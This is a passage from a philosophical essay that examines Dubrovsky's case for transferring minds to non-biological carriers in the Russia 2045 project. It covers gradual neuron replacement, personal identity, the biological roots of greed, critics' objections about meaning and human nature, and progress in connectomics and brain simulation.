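Vasilyev also considers gradual replacement more promising. A carrier's material can change without ending the person, since living brains replace theirs constantly. Nobody knows whether this still holds when the new parts are artificial. Searle's arguments suggest that consciousness would fade as the neurons were replaced, but Vasilyev finds them unconvincing. David Chalmers argued that consciousness would not change at all.

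Chalmers imagines a brain in which an artificial circuit duplicates the function of some of the neurons, with a switch that passes control between the two. Suppose the neurons give the person an experience of red and the circuit gives an experience of blue, or none. Each flick of the switch would then change what the person experiences. But the circuit affects the rest of the brain exactly as the neurons do, so the person would behave the same way and say the same things. They could not notice the change or mention it. Chalmers thinks this is absurd, and concludes that the experience would most likely stay the same.

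Vasilyev objects that this argument has a hidden premise. It assumes that an artificial part can reproduce everything a neuron contributes to behaviour, and whether it can depends on what consciousness itself contributes. Suppose consciousness adds something of its own to the work of the physical processes. Engineers then have two options:

- They can build that contribution into the new parts. The parts now produce the right behaviour without any help from consciousness, so there is no longer a reason to think consciousness is present. The patient would go on talking about inner experiences, but a machine with this design would do so anyway.
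- They can reproduce only the physical contribution and hope that the new parts generate consciousness, which will supply the rest. Nothing guarantees that they will. If they don't, the patient may behave quite differently, and Chalmers can no longer say that the change would go unnoticed.

Chalmers's argument works better if consciousness is identical with brain processes, if it has no effect on behaviour, or if something mental underlies all physical reality (panpsychism). Vasilyev finds serious problems in all three views. Nobody can say how to check whether a mental state and a brain process are identical or merely occur together. If consciousness had no effect on behaviour, there would be no need to suppose that other people have it. Panpsychists cannot explain how the tiny experiences of particles combine into a human one. He concludes that nobody can predict what gradual replacement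 would do. People could be sure of surviving it only if the new parts were indistinguishable from the old.

Dubrovsky would probably reject Vasilyev's list of options. He holds that thoughts affect behaviour as information that brain processes carry, and he insists that experience is not an "add-on" to those processes. On this view, an artificial part that carried the same information in the same code would have the same effects, and engineers would have no separate mental contribution to leave out or build in.

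This is a real alternative, but it only moves the difficulty, so Vasilyev's verdict stands for now. The new part would have to carry the information *as experience*, and most of the information in a brain isn't experienced at all. If Dubrovsky says the right organization is enough to guarantee experience, he comes close to functionalism, which he criticises in the same 2018 article for reducing experience to something else. If he says it isn't enough, he has no guarantee that the new part would carry the information as experience.

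Even gradual replacement can produce duplicates. If a surgeon kept every neuron she removed and later put them back together in a second skull, one candidate would have the unbroken history and the other would have all the original parts. Vasilyev's rule would choose the first, as would Dubrovsky if he relied on continuous self-organization. That seems right to me, though less obviously so than in Anna's case. Speed is another problem. Replacing one neuron a day looks like conversion, while replacing all of them in a second looks like destroying a brain and installing a copy, and neither philosopher says at what speed one becomes the other.

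### How much of the person would be left

Vasilyev warns that even people who survived gradual replacement might hardly recognise themselves afterwards. Dubrovsky also expected a great change, but he welcomed it. In the immortality essay, he writes that human biology determines our basic values, including life, health, family, mother, father, children, the pleasures of the senses and the satisfaction of hunger and thirst, and to a considerable extent love, power and beauty. In his view, a being without a biological body would be free of pain, illness, tiredness, low urges and old age, and its values would be much higher than ours.

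A year later Dubrovsky named the values he expected to last: goodness, beauty, truth, justice, love, freedom, creativity and spiritual elevation. Love and beauty are on both lists. He says the higher values will be "cleansed" of their biological conditioning and filled with new content that people today cannot imagine. But Anna loves a particular person, her son. If her attachment to him depends on having been a body that bore and fed a child, it is not clear what would remain of it after the cleansing.

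M. V. Dolinina develops this point in *Who Will Be Resurrected in a Cybernetic Avatar?* (2014), a paper from a conference that Russia 2045 supported. She cites Dubrovsky's essay and objects that experience happens to a living creature in its surroundings. She relies on the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals perceive the world as a set of opportunities for bodies like theirs, and on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who wrote "I am my body". She argues that an avatar would only imitate sensations, with no living creature to receive them, and that its user would have no reason to trust the world it displayed.

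Dolinina's argument supports the need for a body more than her intended conclusion, the need for a *living* one, because a robot with limbs and sensors also has surroundings that offer it some actions and not others. Her argument does count against the last stage of Itskov's plan, in which a mind might have only a hologram for a body. It also fits Dubrovsky's own theory, perhaps more closely than he would want, since he counts the relation to one's own body among the seven that define the self and says that each affects the rest.

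None of this proves that the person would be gone. Vasilyev distinguishes the "I" that continues through a life from the character traits that come and go, which is why someone can say "I've become a completely different person in ten years" without contradicting himself. Dubrovsky can't separate the two as easily, because he places inherited dispositions in the Ego-system itself and treats stable values as part of the structure that directs a person's wishes and thoughts. Removing these dispositions and values would alter the system that is supposed to keep the person the same.

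Dubrovsky wants the transfer to change people as well as preserve them, because he hopes it will free them from greed, aggression and selfishness, which he traces to their biology. But a faithful transfer would preserve a greedy man's greed along with the rest of his personality. Dubrovsky's best answer would be that people first survive the transfer and then change slowly through their own efforts. His 2013 article leaves room for this, because it makes individual self-improvement a necessary part of the process. An old woman is the same person as the child she once was, although she shares few of that child's wishes, and perhaps a thousand-year-old being could likewise be the same person who was transferred.

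Some critics object more broadly that whatever came out of the transfer would no longer be human. In *The Project of "Cybernetic Immortality"* (2014), I. V. Dyomin quotes the philosopher V. I. Samokhvalova's warning that people can't cross certain natural limits without ceasing to be human. Dyomin replies that she has confused human nature with human essence. He takes our nature to be the biological material we happen to be made of, and our essence to be the ability to go beyond whatever we have been given, so a person could lose their biology and remain human. That may be a good answer to Samokhvalova, but it doesn't settle whether Anna would survive the transfer. Everyone has this ability, so finding it in the machine would not show that the machine was her.

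## Why he thought humanity should attempt it, and what critics answered

Dubrovsky wanted the transfer to help prevent the collapse of civilisation, as well as to lengthen the lives of the people who chose it. In his 2013 article on human nature, he argues that human biology is leading civilisation towards collapse, and that people must therefore alter their biology or leave it behind. If he is right, even someone who doubts that Anna would survive her scan has a reason to take the project seriously.

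### Greed and biology

Dubrovsky defines human nature as the traits found in every period and every people. He thinks their constancy suggests they are biological. The Greek philosopher Theophrastus described character types 2,300 years ago, and Dubrovsky sees the same types today. In ancient Rome, Pliny the Younger complained that people seemed to belong to their property rather than own it. Dubrovsky blames the world's problems on insatiable consumption, aggression and excessive selfishness.

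He thinks people inherit altruism too, and cites the Soviet geneticist Vladimir Efroimson on baboons that sacrifice themselves when a leopard attacks the troop. But most people do not have enough of it to sustain a better society. Soviet communism was the most ambitious attempt to build one, and in his view it failed because it contradicted human nature. Neither force nor "communist upbringing" could make up for the shortage of altruism. He also writes that humanity uses up in nine months what the Earth produces in twelve, and that people are in a cycle of producing more to consume more and consuming more to produce more.

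In a 2012 article on the biological roots of the crisis, Dubrovsky argues that humans inherited a destructive trait from animals, which direct almost all their activity outwards, towards food, shelter and mates. The trait does little harm in animals because their needs stay the same. But human needs grow without limit, and humans have never put comparable effort into understanding or changing themselves. He compares humanity to a tumour that kills the body it lives on.

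The weak point in Dubrovsky's argument is that if Romans were as greedy as people are now, greed alone cannot explain why consumption has grown so much since. Technology, population and economic institutions must account for much of the difference, and people can change those without changing their genes. Dubrovsky partly concedes this when he says that selfishness is growing especially fast among institutions.

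Dubrovsky lists holes in the ozone layer among the results of unrestrained consumption, but this example also counts against him. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, and the layer has begun to recover. This problem was easier than most because manufacturers could find substitutes. The recovery shows only that reform sometimes works with people as they are, but Dubrovsky's argument depends on such reform failing.

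### The genome or a new carrier

Dubrovsky expects the crisis to reach its critical point around the middle of the century, based on mathematical models and work by the philosopher Vyacheslav Stepin and the psychologist Akop Nazaretyan. After that, he sees either the decline and death of humanity or a new level of social organisation. He thinks that to reach the new level, people must either rebuild the human genome, and with it their needs and behaviour, or embody mind and personality in a non-biological system. In 2012 he introduced this choice with "one thing is clear", but a year later he wrote that there were "most likely" only two options.

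He prefers the non-biological route, and gives seven reasons that fall into four groups:

- **Risk.** Changes to the genome could start an uncontrollable chain of mutations and produce creatures that leave humans no place on Earth. The results of digital modelling are easier to control.
- **Available science.** Computing, cybernetics and robotics already have a fairly developed theory, and psychology and neuroscience can contribute. The work also fits the way nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing, cognitive science and social technologies are converging. Dubrovsky wants the humanities and social sciences to lead this convergence, so that someone deals with the ethics, the law and the dangers.
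- **Resources.** Beings without biological bodies could consume information instead of matter and energy and stop destroying their environment. Life on Earth could then recover and last for many thousands of years.
- **Survival.** The route leads towards cybernetic immortality and makes it easier to settle space. It also protects the human mind from a war or a cosmic catastrophe that destroyed all biological life.

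The argument about risk is one-sided. Dubrovsky worries that genetically altered creatures might crowd humans out, but tireless machine minds might do the same. The argument about resources rests on the assumption that people over-consume because they have bodies, yet they already want many things no body needs, such as status. Computers also need electricity and materials, and minds that engineers could copy might multiply quickly. The argument about survival is better, because a mind that could live without air or food would be harder to wipe out, but a new artificial mind would serve that purpose as well as a transferred person.

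People also have options besides these two. They can change laws, prices and technologies, as they did with the ozone layer, or combine the two routes by altering some genes and replacing some organs. Dubrovsky would answer that half-measures are too slow, but his own remedy is even slower. He describes the change in mass consciousness as a long evolutionary process. In his immortality essay, he expects another long and extremely difficult period of social change *after* engineers have solved the technical problem. Even if the engineers finished in 2045, as the movement planned, billions of people would still be living in biological bodies when the crisis arrived.

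To start the project, Dubrovsky calls for a powerful social force with money, technology and state support, and he is surprised that the United Nations has not taken the lead. He admits that such movements have often died out or had unintended results. But if selfish people can organise a project on this scale, they may also be able to organise themselves to consume less.

### Neo-humanity

Dubrovsky thinks such a project is unlikely to end in the outcome many people fear, a cold machine civilisation that is perfectly rational and indifferent to everything humans care about. He argues that the altruistic side of human nature cannot be rooted out, and that the higher values that rest on it will outlast our biology. He therefore speaks of "neo-humanity" and rejects the word "post-humanity". The term "neo-humanity" may not be his own. Ilya Dyomin's *"Cybernetic Immortality" and the Transformation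 of Human Nature* (2014) credits it to Itskov, who used it in the title of the movement's declaration. Dubrovsky also expects computer networks to give rise to a planetary consciousness that would exist alongside individual minds.

His reassurance conflicts with his diagnosis, because he says that altruism, like selfishness, arose through biological evolution and depends on genes. Leaving biology behind would therefore remove the basis of both, so he needs some reason to expect that love would survive the change and greed would not. Engineers might choose which traits to keep, but then the character of neo-humanity would depend on the engineers and whoever paid them, who would still be biological humans. Dubrovsky also says that nobody today can imagine what neo-humanity will live for, which makes it hard to be confident that its aims will be kind.

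It is also unclear whether everyone would be included. Olga Popova raises this problem in *Immortal Machines*, a chapter of Tishchenko's collection *Man as an NBIC Machine* (2014), where she discusses Turchin and Joslyn's "Cybernetic Manifesto". Turchin and Joslyn expect immortal people to merge into "superbeings", but think that probably only a small part of humanity will want to, and that the rest will remain "human plankton". Dubrovsky does not repeat this, and it would not fit his argument, because a crisis caused by mass consumption would continue if only a few people left their bodies.

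### Would an endless life have a point?

The Russian philosopher Vladislav Lektorsky argued in 2012 that an immortal being would have no love, compassion or courage, because it would not need them. He thought it would also lose the incentive to create anything, so life without death would lose its meaning. He was still defending humanism in 2025, in *Humanism versus Transhumanism*, published in *Filosofskie nauki*, the journal Dubrovsky edited.

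Dubrovsky accepts that many present purposes would disappear, but he asks how lofty the purposes that fill most of our lives are, and he expects better ones to replace them. He writes that death has a deep meaning for biological evolution, because life could not develop without it, but loses all significance in cybernetic evolution.

In this reply, Dubrovsky confuses what death does for a species with what it does for a person. Generations of mayflies have to die for mayflies to evolve, but that doesn't show whether a human life would be better without an end. Lektorsky's objection is about the person, and Dubrovsky answers it mainly by promising purposes that nobody can yet describe.

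Dyomin has a better answer, which distinguishes mortality from finitude. Mortality belongs to the biological material people are made of, while finitude belongs to human existence as such, so a person who overcame death would still be limited. This seems right, because someone who never aged would still have to choose some things over others, and could miss a daughter's childhood and never get it back. An accident could also destroy an artificial body, so courage and compassion would still be useful. Dyomin adds that Lektorsky's premise is no more plausible than its opposite, that death makes life meaningless.

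Boredom is a harder problem. Popova complains that Russia 2045 ignored the risks and moral conflicts of an endless life, and turns to an essay by the English philosopher Bernard Williams about Elina Makropulos. Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, has spent three centuries at the same age and no longer cares about anything. Williams thought people keep going because of "categorical" desires, which give them a reason to stay alive, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. He argued that these desires would run out over an endless life.

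Popova acknowledges that engineers might avoid this by building a being that never feels bored. It might have one categorical desire, to go on existing, and satisfy it forever. But it would have lost the ability to look forward to new desires, which is a large part of what people value in living. She also accepts that a longer life has room for things that a short one does not. Dubrovsky expects his neo-humans to create on a cosmic scale, which would at least give them plenty to do, but he does not explain why they would never tire of it.

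In *Transhumanism on a possibility of real immortality* (2024), Nikolai Gubanov and Larisa Cheremnykh consider whether people naturally come to want death. The biologist Ilya Mechnikov thought that an "instinct of death" would appear after a full life of 90 to 140 years, just as tiredness comes after a day's work. He believed he had seen it in Leo Tolstoy, who wrote in his diary that death had become almost desirable. Gubanov and Cheremnykh point out that Tolstoy had just been seriously ill. They suggest that people who stayed healthy and did not age would never want to die.

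That is a reasonable reading of the diary. They are less convincing when they cite Tolstoy and Dostoevsky to support the claim that life needs immortality to have meaning. Dostoevsky meant the immortality of the soul, together with faith in God. Tolstoy believed that death puts people in new and better conditions for the same work, which gives them little reason to avoid it.

### The charge of fantasy

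Dubrovsky's favourite comparison is spaceflight, which also sounded fantastic at first, but so did many ideas that never worked. In the immortality essay, he says so many scientists are sceptical because the scale of the project overwhelms them, they fear their superiors, and charlatans and religious myths have given immortality a bad name. Some of this may be true, but it doesn't show that their doubts are mistaken.

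Dubrovsky's more substantial answer is the two lines of research he describes. In the first, neuroscientists would find out how the brain produces subjective reality, and engineers would then build a similar structure from other materials. He allowed at most fifteen years for a breakthrough. The newspaper *Vzglyad* published the essay on 25 October 2012, so that period ends in October 2027.

Neuroscientists have learned a great deal since then, but they disagree about how experience arises. In 2025 a large collaboration published a direct test of two leading theories, integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory, whose supporters had agreed in advance on what each predicted. The results supported some predictions of each theory and contradicted important parts of both. Researchers can now seriously test such theories, but this is not the breakthrough Dubrovsky hoped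 for.

Work on copying brains has advanced further. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Another team turned the diagram into a simple computer model and used it to predict which neurons respond to sugar and make the fly feed. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The project had also recorded the activity of many of the neurons there while the mouse was alive. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and nobody had emulated one by December 2026.

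Another obstacle, besides size, is that a wiring diagram shows which neurons are connected, but not everything about how strongly they affect each other or how those effects change as the animal learns. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions reported a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from data on many mice, so it does not reproduce any particular one. Avatar C would need a model of *Anna's* brain, including whatever holds her memories.

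The second line of research is to model conscious thought directly, without waiting for neuroscience. Dubrovsky identified this with artificial intelligence and artificial life, and expected serious breakthroughs soon. He was right about artificial intelligence, but it didn't advance in the way he described. Language models learned mostly from enormous amounts of text, and their builders did not start from an analysis of what it is like to think. Their success is therefore little evidence of whether his method would produce experience.

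Dubrovsky also argues that the project would be worthwhile long before it reached its goal, because it would improve prosthetics, medical equipment and the decoding of brain activity. This is his safest argument because it holds even if nobody ever becomes immortal. But governments can fund better prosthetics without pursuing immortality, so he also has to argue that a great goal inspires scientists in a way that practical goals do not.

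### Critics of the goal itself

Some critics would oppose the project even if it worked. Yanes-Fernandez (2019), in *David I. Dubrovsky and Merab Mamardashvili*, contrasts Dubrovsky with Mamardashvili, a Georgian philosopher who also spent his life studying consciousness. In a speech on Europe's responsibility, Mamardashvili described a fulfilled humanity that unites the Graeco-Roman and Judeo-Christian traditions. Yanes-Fernandez sees a rival ideal in Dubrovsky, a "cyber-superman" who merges a human mind with a digital brain, and argues that this would turn personhood into "cyborghood". In his subtitle, he calls the change Adam's second fall. He concludes that Mamardashvili's philosophy is incompatible with such a being.

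The contrast between Mamardashvili and Dubrovsky is real. Mamardashvili holds that being human is something people achieve by constant effort, not a natural condition. If so, a person transferred to a new body would have to make the same effort as before. Dubrovsky could accept much of this, because he includes individual self-improvement in the process. Yet he expects a change of body to remove the worst of human greed and aggression, which on Mamardashvili's view is a mistake. The term "cyber-superman" describes Dubrovsky's goal less accurately, since he sees such a mixture as only a transitional stage.

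Andrei Voronin, of the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, also names Dubrovsky in *Time and Eternity in the "Russia 2045" Project* (2015). He agrees that each person lives in a "subjective reality" of their own, but stresses that people also live in a shared culture and become persons by growing up in it. Nobody, he argues, can grow a personality in a test tube. He says the promised immortality would go to an avatar or a computer model and not to the human being, but he argues this in less detail than Vasilyev does.

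Voronin's more original objection is that human culture depends on the succession of generations and the stages of life, from childhood to old age. If people stopped dying, he argues, they would have to rebuild that culture, including the informal ways in which the young learn how to live. He also fears what would happen if businesses sold immortality for profit. He wants experts in ethics and the humanities to review such projects. Dubrovsky similarly wanted those disciplines to take a leading role, but the two disagree about whether a review could end in a refusal.

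Vladimir Kutyrev, a conservative philosopher from Nizhny Novgorod, rejects the project entirely. In the introduction to *The Last Kiss: Man as Tradition* (2015), he attacks transhumanism in general, with the "Immortality 2045" doctrine as a Russian example, and does not single out Dubrovsky. He writes that an individual's death is bearable because humanity renews itself and each generation lives for the next. For him, the true end of the world would be the replacement of humans by something else, even something superior. He calls transferring consciousness to silicon "dead immortality". A later summary of his position, *V. A. Kutyrev's Phenomenological Substantialism Program*, describes digital immortality as self-deception, the same fault that Dubrovsky finds in people who ignore the coming crisis.

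Kutyrev and Dubrovsky both want to save humanity, but they define it differently. For Kutyrev, humanity is a living species of men and women who have children, so a successful transfer of everyone would make it extinct. Dubrovsky thinks humanity survives wherever its mind and higher values do. Kutyrev gives little reason why a thinking, loving being without a biological body should have no value. But he is right that people can care about the species itself as well as its values, and Dubrovsky offers them nothing that would make up for losing it.

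### A defence that keeps the brain

Gubanov and Cheremnykh are much friendlier to the project. They adopt Dubrovsky's principles about functions and information and add a third, that everything in the world can in principle be known. They conclude that scientists will be able to discover how the brain produces experience and then use this knowledge to build a system from non-biological parts that also has experiences.

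They set out the argument but do not fully trust it. They suspect that the principle about functions has exceptions, and that a mind may need proteins and nucleic acids. They also quote Nazaretyan, whose essay appeared in the 2013 volume Dubrovsky edited. Nazaretyan warned that changing the material would alter a person far more than age or injury does, so the hope of preserving the old personality was a little disingenuous. He preferred a new kind of mind that would combine biological and electronic carriers.

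Gubanov and Cheremnykh consider four forms of endless life. They think a bodiless existence as a computer program is hardly feasible, and that people would probably not choose it because it would leave no place for family, music, sport or cooking. They also have doubts about moving a mind into a wholly artificial body. They think the most likely forms are a genetically modified person with technical improvements and a human brain in an artificial body. The first combines the two routes that Dubrovsky asked humanity to choose between. The second is Itskov's Avatar B, which does not depend on Dubrovsky's theory.
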